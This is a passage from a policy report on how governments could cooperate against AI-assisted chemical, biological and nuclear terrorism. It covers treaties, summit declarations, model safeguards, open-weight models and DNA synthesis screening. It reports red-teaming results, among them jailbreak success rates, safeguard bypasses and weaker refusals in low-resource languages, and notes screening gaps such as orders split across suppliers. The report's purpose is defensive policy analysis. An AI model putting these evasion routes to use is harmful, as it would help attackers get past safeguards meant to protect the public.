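Clause 2 requires "appropriate effective" laws, so governments could also argue that a country's laws aren't effective if it is home to a leading AI company and has no rules on weapons-related misuse. They would struggle to enforce the requirement. A Council committee, with a mandate until 2032, collects states' reports on the laws they have passed, but it doesn't investigate plots or punish anyone. The United States and China could also veto any resolution directed at them.

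So Resolution 1540 applies much more clearly to the user than to the developer. States tell the committee which laws they have, but the resolution leads them to share very little of the information needed to monitor misuse. Clause 3(c) asks for international cooperation against trafficking "when necessary", which could cover the DNA order in country C, but the resolution doesn't oblige country B to tell country A about a worrying conversation.

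### Where a duty to warn does exist

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires a government that learns of preparations for an attack with radioactive material or a nuclear device to take steps to inform the other states concerned without delay. The United States, China and Russia have all joined. If American officials learned that someone in China was using an AI model to plan a radiological attack, they would already have a legal duty to tell the Chinese government.

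The duty to share information has broad exceptions. A state can withhold anything if sharing it would break the state's own law or endanger its security, and an intelligence service could almost always say that revealing a source would endanger security. The convention also binds governments, not companies, so the duty begins only when someone in the government has the information.

For chemical and biological attacks, the nearest equivalent is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, which covers devices that release toxic chemicals or germs. Members must cooperate to prevent such attacks by exchanging "accurate and verified information". That wording fits a laboratory found by police better than an early warning, which might rest on six weeks of odd questions from an account with a false name. Such evidence is unverified and may be inaccurate. The clearest duty to warn therefore does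 not cover chemical and biological weapons, even though AI helps more with these than with other weapons of mass destruction.

### One partnership that works and one that stopped

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction began in 2002 as a G8 programme to secure and destroy leftover Soviet weapons. The G7 now leads the partnership, which has 31 members. It sets no binding rules. Its members pay for projects, such as a system for tracking chemicals that cross borders and an Interpol tool that searches large amounts of data for early signs of biological threats.

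In June 2025, Canada, which chaired the partnership that year, brought weapons specialists and technology companies together in England. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a rapporteur's summary of the meeting, describes existing efforts on new technologies as mostly isolated and improvised. It recommends a common framework for assessing risks, exercises based on invented plots, and work on testing and monitoring AI models. It also says that the large AI companies invest in safeguards, while smaller start-ups may not realise that their products could help someone make a weapon. These recommendations came from a workshop and did not bind any government.

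The partnership is well suited to such ideas because it has money and can act without every country's consent. However, neither China nor Russia takes part, so members cannot easily use it to share warnings with rivals.

The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006 and led it together, and 89 countries eventually joined. Members accepted voluntary principles and practised detecting smuggled material, tracing its origin and responding to an attack. These exercises let officials from rival countries learn whom to call and what the other side would need to know, without revealing real cases.

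The initiative stopped meeting in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Both founders still opposed nuclear terrorism, but they ran the initiative jointly, and there was no one else to keep it going when they stopped working together. It ended before ChatGPT was released, so it had no chance to consider how chatbots might help terrorists.

### Declarations without legal force

Since 2023, governments have discussed advanced AI at a series of summits. Their declarations are not legally binding, but they show what states are willing to agree to. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether by accident or on purpose, and named biotechnology as a particular concern.

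The ministers' statement from Seoul in May 2024 is much more precise. Its signatories recognised that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and they named both weapons conventions and Resolution 1540. They said they would work on thresholds for such risks before the next summit. This is about as close as any intergovernmental text has come to the subject, but China didn't sign it.

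Later summits moved away from the subject. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the promised thresholds did not appear. China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 had more than 80 supporters and was mainly about access to AI and its benefits. So far, AI agreements with broad membership have not included precise language about weapons.

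China's own documents are fairly explicit about AI misuse. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to prevent terrorists from misusing AI, and also objects to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could help people without expertise design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American negotiators who want a sentence on non-state actors in the bilateral agreement could take it almost word for word from these documents.

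In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters, which should include a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot but would exclude a government's weapons programme. The panel could usefully settle which claims about uplift the evidence supports, and its conclusions might carry more weight in developing countries than those of an American company. Neither body has secure channels or investigators, so neither could handle a live case. The United States opposed the panel's appointment, so it is unlikely to give the panel sensitive test results.

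### A red line or graded levels

Many scientists want governments to go beyond declarations and agree on "red lines", things AI systems must never do. Chinese and Western researchers who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement appeared to be in sight in November.

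The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed a more flexible approach based on graded "risk changes and response levels". Governments would match their response to how much the danger has risen.

A red line is easy to understand and repeat. Officials don't have to negotiate during a crisis about whether a violation matters, and a government that openly crosses the line knows how others will judge it. The existing weapons bans work like this. For example, nobody proposes a permitted level of nerve agent attacks.

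The word "substantially" makes this line hard to apply. The Boston trial could easily have missed a doubling of novices' odds of success, so two honest governments could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it. A fixed line also means that nobody has to act until a model crosses it. The action required then may be drastic, perhaps withdrawing a product that earns billions, so governments would be tempted to conclude that the evidence wasn't quite strong enough.

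Graded levels suit uncertain evidence better than a red line does. A new model that outperforms specialists on written questions might count as a low level, at which governments only exchange test results. If novices using the model then did markedly better in a laboratory trial, the next level might require stricter account checks. Credible signs of a plot would trigger a direct warning. A government may also be more willing to admit that a risk has moved up a level than that its leading company has crossed a red line.

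But levels can lose their meaning. From 2002 to 2011 the United States published a colour-coded terrorism alert that never fell to its two lowest levels, and most people learned to ignore it. Someone also has to decide when to change the level. Governments that rate their own companies' models will tend to assign low levels, while rivals on a joint committee can argue about the level for months as the dangerous model stays on sale.

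A red line works best for conduct, because it is fairly clear whether a government or company has knowingly helped a terrorist or ignored a plot it had recognised. Graded levels work better for a model's capabilities, which increase by degrees and are hard to measure. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework that combines the two approaches, with "yellow lines" that give early warning before a model reaches a red one.

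### What holds a norm that nobody can check

Almost every government accepts the aim of stopping terrorists from getting a nuclear weapon, even though no inspector can confirm that every government is doing its best to achieve it. States that agreed on little else joined the treaties and exercises that support this aim.

Self-interest explains most of this. A state that locks up its uranium protects its own cities as well as those of other countries, so it has a reason to comply even if others don't. A careless state also risks blame, because laboratories can often work out where smuggled material came from. Laws and habits then make the norm less dependent on any one leader. Once a country has made nuclear smuggling a crime and trained its border guards, it tends to go on catching smugglers whatever its relations with the United States or Russia.

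The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack is weak evidence that the norm works, since the material is very hard to get anyway. Biological weapons are a tougher test. CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping these weapons from becoming as widespread as commentators feared. Yet the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while it was a member. When nobody can check compliance, a norm seems to hold if states want the result for their own reasons, but to fail if a state wants the weapon and expects to hide it.

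Inspections do not guarantee compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Britain told its members in November 2026 that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the treaty. It accused Russia of using nerve agents on British soil and against Alexei Navalny, and toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Inspectors and laboratories can establish that a violation happened, which gives other states firmer grounds for a response.

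A norm against AI-assisted terrorism has some of the advantages of the norm against nuclear terrorism. Every government wants terrorists to fail, and chat records could link an attack to a particular company's model, much as forensic tests link nuclear material to a reactor. The analogy is weaker for safeguards, which cost a country's companies money and drive away customers, while many of the people they protect live abroad. A government might sincerely oppose bioterrorism and still let its companies release open-weight models with few protections, particularly if it believes a rival will do the same.

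Governments can partly make up for the lack of inspections with actions that others can see, such as passing a law against AI-assisted weapons work, prosecuting someone under it, or requiring companies to publish how they test their models. Each is harder to do insincerely than signing a summit declaration, though none would reveal what a secret state laboratory was doing.

### Why developing countries are wary

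Most of the states joining any worldwide norm would be developing countries, and many of them have seen non-proliferation rules used against their industries. The weapons treaties were partly a bargain in which members gave up the weapons in return for promised access to peaceful uses of biology, chemistry and nuclear energy. Exporting countries then set up groups such as the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls, and importing countries have complained ever since that suppliers refuse legitimate orders.

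This dispute is one of the main obstacles in the biological working group. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters insist on their sovereign right to refuse any export that might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested after the August session. According to CBW Events, the strongest disagreements go back decades and no text has ever satisfied everyone.

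Through Resolution 1540, the 15 members of the Security Council imposed lasting legal duties on every country. Several developing states objected that most countries had had no vote. Rules on AI that a few rich governments and companies wrote among themselves would meet the same objection. The Wilton Park report acknowledges that many governments of developing countries still play little part in discussions about weapons and new technology.

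The fear is reasonable in the case of AI. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, it made no exception for a doctor in Kenya or a vaccine researcher in Brazil. Checks on customers can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A biologist at a famous university can prove who she is in minutes, but one at a small institute unknown to foreign suppliers may wait weeks for DNA or never get it. Filters that block detailed questions about viruses also block people trying to stop an outbreak.

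China presents itself as the champion of these countries. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that eliminating biological and chemical threats goes together with sharing the benefits of technology. In 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology over the opposition of most Western states. China has an obvious interest in weakening American export controls, and a government with something to hide can make the same argument. The complaint may still be valid, and Western diplomats who dismiss it as a Chinese talking point will struggle to reach consensus.

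Part of the complaint has good answers. Poor countries with weak health systems would suffer badly if a contagious virus escaped anywhere, so they gain from controls on misuse. Suppliers cannot give up the right to refuse a dangerous order, but they can explain refusals, set deadlines for decisions and let customers appeal. Governments can offer help with laboratories and disease surveillance alongside the controls.

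The working group has tried to strike such a bargain. Its draft pairs the scientific advisory mechanism with a second one for international cooperation and assistance, and delegates arranged the two texts to mirror each other. The assistance would depend on a trust fund. Developing countries first asked for regular contributions from all members, then settled for voluntary ones. In August the United States objected to letting non-members of the convention contribute, a restriction that would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands said it probably wouldn't pay into the fund if the EU couldn't.

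## Which safeguards could developers and governments adopt in common?

If one country makes its AI models harder to misuse, someone planning an attack can turn to another country's. Chan wants the United States and China to prevent this safety arbitrage with common guidelines.

The weakest AI system that people can easily get largely sets the level of protection for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A refuses 95% of would-be attackers, while model B, which is equally capable and easy to get, refuses 40%. Fifty attackers start with each. If nobody switches, about 32 of the 100 get help. If everyone who is refused tries the other model, only the 38% whom both models refuse (0.95 × 0.40) go without help, so 62 get it. Raising A's refusal rate to 99% would lower this only to about 60, but raising B's to 70% would lower it to about 34.

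Not all real attackers are so persistent. Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up his vehicle in Las Vegas, simply asked ChatGPT. A more permissive model may also give worse answers, so safeguards on the best models are worth having even if other models lack them. But Anthropic's first biological case fits the calculation well, since the platform Anthropic banned went on to send biology questions to more permissive models.

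### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around this training, so many developers add separate programs called filters. An input filter checks the user's question, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own test, published in January 2025. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased computing use by about 24%. The UK AI Security Institute has since got around the safeguards of every system it has examined, though this now takes its experts much longer.

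The extra refusals, though only 0.38%, fall mostly on people who work on biology or write about it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the article was much more annoying to research because Anthropic switches such conversations to a weaker model. This would be a more serious problem for a vaccine scientist.

Filters also work unevenly across languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from Switzerland, found fewer refusals in a language with little training data. Someone planning an attack can switch languages more easily than move to another country, so a common standard should require developers to test their safeguards in many languages.

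### Checking who is asking

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by giving different people different levels of help. Anyone might ask about general biology, while only researchers who have proved who they are and where they work could get detailed help with dangerous viruses. The filters for everyone else could then be stricter.

Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers such checks would stop. Anthropic's biological cases suggest that trained scientists could often pass them or get around them through a reseller. Checks would probably work better against novices.

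Identity checks would mostly burden researchers at little-known institutes, and people in repressive countries have good reasons not to give their names to a chatbot. China would find the checks easier to introduce because, according to ChinaTalk, it already verifies most people's identities online or elsewhere in daily life. Developers could spare researchers repeated checks by accepting one another's approvals. American and Chinese developers would struggle to do this because each side would have to trust the other's judgement about which laboratories are legitimate.

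### Testing before release

Developers usually begin by testing a model with automated questions about dangerous subjects, then ask experts to try to misuse it. Some also run uplift studies. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon combined automated tests with uplift studies to judge whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction. One test used pictures of chemical structures. Experts had written correct answers for the safe questions and rules for refusing the dangerous ones, so a model couldn't score well just by refusing everything. A common test should also include harmless questions, otherwise developers will be tempted to pass it by making their models refuse chemists' legitimate questions.

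Tests protect people only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Developers increasingly judge their results against models that are already available. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's Code World Model performed no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that releasing it openly was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, calling the model's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and citing an uplift trial that showed no gain over a comparable open model.

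Judging a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can be downloaded for free. But this approach lets the least careful developer set the baseline. Once one company openly releases a model that gives real help with a weapon, every later developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no danger. Governments could prevent this by also agreeing on a fixed level of danger above which a developer needs stronger safeguards, whatever its competitors have released.

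The tests are also uneven. The chemical test in *Beam Model Technical Report* is multiple-choice, and the report acknowledges that a high score doesn't demonstrate an ability to make weapons. A low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to give good advice on the harder steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

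A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals cannot extract it. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 by filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and later attempts to teach them the removed material were much less effective. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

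That makes filtering promising for open-weight models, where other safeguards are weakest. The test was small-scale, though, and a frontier model might be able to infer the missing material from the other science in its training data. Filtering too broadly would also make a model worse at medicine. Governments could help by providing a confidential list of the most dangerous material, but it would not stay confidential for long if every developer in the world received it.

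#### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised models trained on DNA or protein data. They can't give a novice step-by-step guidance, but they may help an expert create something new. A study in *Science* in August 2026 reported AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. All 16 infect bacteria and could help treat disease. The developers of Evo, the family of models behind the work, had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the original training data.

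Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found safeguards in only 3% of the about 375 biological models it surveyed in early 2025. University laboratories make many biological design tools and publish them so that others can check and extend the work. These laboratories rarely have a security team. Training a small design tool also takes far less computing power than training a chatbot, so rules that apply only above a computing threshold would miss most of these tools.

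Developers of the riskiest tools could run them on their own servers, check who wants to use them and record the designs the tools produce. This would slow legitimate research and make the tools harder for other scientists to examine. These controls make sense for a tool that can design viruses that infect humans, but would be excessive for one that only predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins. Research funders are well placed to draw this distinction, because they can require a safety review before they pay for a tool.

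### Protecting the weights

All these measures except data filtering fail if someone steals the model's weights (its parameters), because the thief can then run the model without account checks or monitoring. In 2024 RAND described five levels of security for weights, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. Most terrorist groups could not steal a well-guarded model, but they might get a copy that someone else stole and leaked.

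Securing model weights has little effect on ordinary customers and mostly burdens the company's own researchers, whose access to their models is restricted. Companies also have a commercial reason to protect weights that were expensive to train, so governments wouldn't have to persuade them that security is worthwhile.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret. Countries have done something similar with encryption, agreeing on international standards that each could build into its own secure systems. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest research into ways for outsiders to confirm that a company has suitable security without getting access to the weights. Any such inspection would have to avoid revealing weaknesses, since the United States and China each suspect the other of trying to steal technology.

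### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these protections. Users can remove the refusals, and filters that run on the developer's servers don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt the model to a new task, and that standard tests often miss the damage. The developer can't recall the model if a danger is discovered later.

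#### How far behind are they?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The figures may not be strictly comparable, and a model that trails by four months in general ability could be further behind in virology. Still, governments should assume that open-weight models will soon be able to do anything closed models can do today.

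The gap between closed and open models is also useful, because tests on a new closed model give early warning of what open models will be able to do. If a closed model crosses a threshold for biological weapons in March, governments may have until about July to improve DNA screening and prepare hospitals before an open model with similar abilities is released. Four months is too short for most legislation, so governments would have to agree beforehand on how to respond to such a result.

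#### Do they refuse?

Chinese researchers published some of the most critical results about Chinese models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, measured how often models refused explicitly dangerous questions about chemistry. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 refused 1.3% and 2.4% of them, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3%. Of all the models tested, only Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b had an acceptable result, refusing 92.7%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

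The American institute CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The requests were not limited to weapons, and CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, but the difference is too large to dismiss as bias.

A later independent evaluation found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer requests related to weapons. ChinaTalk describes the same pattern in leading Chinese models generally.

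Better refusals would stop casual users, and most people who run open models probably never modify them. But refusals would do little against someone determined to remove them, so developers also need to test what an open model can do without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that even this version fell short of the company's "High" risk level. *Apertus 1.5* also reports tests of whether versions without refusals could help someone make a weapon at home. The recipes looked realistic, but none was sufficient on its own or added anything to what is on the web. However, the tests left out biological and nuclear weapons, partly because the paper considers these a concern for frontier models rather than medium-sized ones like Apertus.

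#### Should governments restrict them?

Scientists can examine an open model closely and adapt it, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Countries without a leading AI company can build on open models without depending on the United States or China. Özcan and colleagues cite a surge in African, Asian and Latin American contributors to AI projects, which the software platform GitHub partly attributes to open tools.

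Supporters of open models can also point out that the Boston trial found no clear uplift even from the best closed models of mid-2025 without their filters, and that nobody has publicly linked an open model to a successful biological attack. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that future models will be safe. This is a strong reply because a government can later lift an unnecessary restriction but can't delete every copy of a dangerous model.

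A restriction on open models might not work. Licence terms are easy to ignore. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. If only the United States restricted open models, users would download Chinese ones. If China restricted them too, a developer elsewhere could still release one, though few companies outside the two countries can yet train a model near the frontier.

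A complete ban on publishing models openly would be hard to justify on current evidence. Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, so that developers could publish most models freely and restrict only those that pose credible risks. This is a better approach, provided that developers test each model with its refusals removed. They could still offer a model that fails the test through accounts, or to approved researchers, until society is better prepared.

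Neither leading country has such a rule. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but concentrate on matters like content and users' rights. American policy has moved towards encouraging open models. The European Union's code of practice emphasises safeguards before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards.

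### Screening DNA orders

Someone planning an attack with an unrestricted model's advice still has to turn that advice into something physical. Under synthesis screening, companies that make DNA or RNA to order check the sequence for dangerous material and the customer for a legitimate purpose. Screening works the same way whether the customer's advice came from an American chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook, so it partly makes up for safety arbitrage between models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. This request is easy for AI companies to make because another industry would do the work.

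Many DNA suppliers also want screening to be mandatory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works in the industry, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. Voluntary screening therefore puts the companies that take it seriously at a disadvantage. It has also failed before, as in 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

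#### The American policy of November 2026

A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how suppliers qualify. They must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, for dangerous sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must approve the screening software, and it will also test suppliers and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

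The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and the right to seek more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the institution.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the old framework would have first screened sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, then lowered the minimum to 50 in October 2026. The main improvement is therefore in enforcement. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as welcoming the change from voluntary screening to screening that somebody has to verify.

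The policy's largest gap is that it exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, and terrorists are unlikely to be federally funded. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but that those serving only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Benchtop machines already in laboratories are another gap. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, and 王 cites a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that these machines could still be misused. She also pointed out that scientists can alter a pathogen without having its DNA made from scratch.

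The rules take full effect in October 2027 if NIST finishes its work in time, but it may not get the funding its duties depend on. A later administration could also rewrite the policy. Congress could close the gap for private buyers, and both chambers have bills that would help. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

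#### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's October 2024 guidance covers all suppliers and customers, including those without public funding, but it is voluntary. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance asks customers to say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern and to explain why they need it. Suppliers should check the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. For some organisms, the customer also has to prove that they are legally allowed to have the sequence.

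In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a compulsory system for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. As written, it is much stronger than the American policy, but 27 countries would have to enforce it consistently.

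China has no national requirement to screen DNA orders. ChinaTalk argues that parts of the country's Biosecurity Law could support one, and says that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Some of the largest, including BGI and GenScript, already follow the rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders and customers.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Who must comply |
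|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers they use |
| United Kingdom | Published guidance | Nobody, though it is meant for all suppliers and customers |
| European Union | Proposed law | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though major suppliers screen voluntarily |

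American rules can influence foreign DNA suppliers without a treaty. The United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep selling there. They estimate that this could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would require rules for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. Foreign suppliers could also screen only their American orders.

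#### Orders split among suppliers

Firms with about 80% of the world's DNA production capacity already screen orders, according to ChinaTalk. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, and small companies may be easy to find. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that if companies use different lists of dangerous sequences, a customer can try one company after another until one accepts the order.

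An attacker might also divide a DNA order into pieces so that none looks dangerous. Software can now detect this within a single order. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report, describes an algorithm from Ben-Gurion University in Israel that estimates how hard it would be to join the pieces into a known toxin. On the researchers' test data, it detected every disguised order with no false alarms. It will probably make some mistakes on real orders, which are messier.

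Nobody has a comparable solution for orders split among several companies. 王 cites Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks buyers could still split orders this way under the new American policy. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required ways to detect short sequences that could be combined. NIST could include a similar requirement in its new standards, but a supplier can't recognise the pattern from its own orders alone. Detecting it would require a common service that compares orders from many suppliers, perhaps in encrypted form to protect trade secrets. If the suppliers were in different countries, their governments would have to let the service use foreign orders too.

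The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that attackers shouldn't be able to find out which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 28% of all suppliers would still miss it (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). An attacker choosing at random would probably be caught the first time, but a list of the weak suppliers would let them avoid this. This makes public certification awkward, because legitimate buyers need a list of certified suppliers, which would also help attackers identify the uncertified ones.

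### What rivals could adopt in parallel

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Synthesis screening suits coordination because the United States and China would each be safer if they screened their own orders, even if the other did not. ChinaTalk contrasts this with arms control, where a country that limits its weapons while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Each government could simply introduce a screening rule and let the other see that it had done so.

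The usual objection is that the stricter country would lose business. ChinaTalk argues that ordering DNA takes days, while developing a medicine takes years, so a short check makes little difference to a country's biotechnology industry. This is convincing for the country as a whole, but less so for small DNA suppliers, which do lose orders to cheaper competitors. Governments could help them by paying for the screening software.

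The two countries could also start from ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024 that sets requirements for screening orders of longer DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls it the first globally negotiated standard of its kind, although no country has to adopt it. Washington and Beijing could both write it into law without either accepting the other's rules.

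Refusals and filters are also suitable for states to adopt in parallel. A government can test a rival's public chatbot by asking it questions through an ordinary account, and it can download an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as it likes. This makes open models the easiest for a rival to inspect, although they are the hardest to control after release. If China promised that its developers would leave certain biological abilities out of their open models, American testers could check the models for those abilities.

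Developers that promise to hold back dangerous open models would still need some assurance that others will do the same, because they could lose customers if their rivals kept publishing theirs. Compliance could be fairly simple to check, since a forbidden release would be public. Checking what data a company used for training, or how well it protects its weights, is much harder. A company can show that a model lacks a particular ability more easily than it can prove that a document was never in the training data.

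Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation and judge shared protocols and research on verification to be easier for rivals than shared infrastructure and tests of AI models, whose methods can reveal too much. They see less risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor a model. For example, American and Chinese experts could compare how well their filters separate ordinary chemistry questions from suspicious ones without testing either country's best model on nerve agents.

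| Safeguard | Can each country adopt it alone? | What would a rival need to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Yes | Answers from public models |
| Identity checks for biologists | Yes, but accepting each other's approvals needs trust | How the other side approves laboratories |
| Tests before release | Yes, with agreed thresholds | Whether the tests were honest, which may require sensitive methods |
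| Filtered training data | Yes | The abilities of a released model, since the data itself is hard to inspect |
| Security of weights | Yes | Independent confirmation that doesn't reveal the defences |
| Limits on open release | Possible, but rivals could gain customers | Which models are public and what they can do |
| Synthesis screening | Yes | Published rules and test orders to suppliers |

Synthesis screening becomes an international matter when a supplier refuses a customer. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent suppliers and officials from sharing information about suspicious customers. This information often reveals repeated attempts or a divided order. If a company in Shenzhen refuses an order and the customer then tries one in California, the second company won't know about the refusal unless someone is allowed to tell it, even if both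 follow the same rules.

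## What kind of institution could do the sharing?

Governments could send warnings about AI-assisted weapons plots over a hotline between two rivals, through a joint team of allied analysts, or through a clearing house run by companies or a non-profit body. They could also use an existing weapons organisation or found a new international agency. None of these has handled a publicly known plot involving AI, so the best evidence on how they would perform comes from other fields. Banks, computer security teams and health ministries have each shared warnings with their counterparts abroad for decades, with mixed results.

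### Warning systems for money, computers and disease

A bank that notices an odd payment is in much the same position as the AI company in the four-country plot, because it holds one record and can't see the rest. In most countries it must report the payment to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that sorts such reports and passes the useful ones to the police. The bank isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report. The Egmont Group, founded in 1995, connects more than 170 of these units. A unit that receives information from abroad needs the sender's consent before passing it on, much as it would under originator control.

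The group enforces its secrecy rules. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit, partly over concerns about how the unit protected confidential information. Nigeria then passed a law making the unit independent, and the group readmitted it in 2018. A network for monitoring AI misuse could enforce its rules the same way if its members received something they would not want to lose.

The banks' reports are a less encouraging precedent. Europol found in 2017 that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation. Banks risk fines for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much. Weapons plots are far rarer than money laundering, so AI companies with the same incentives would swamp the police with reports, and an even smaller share would be worth investigating.

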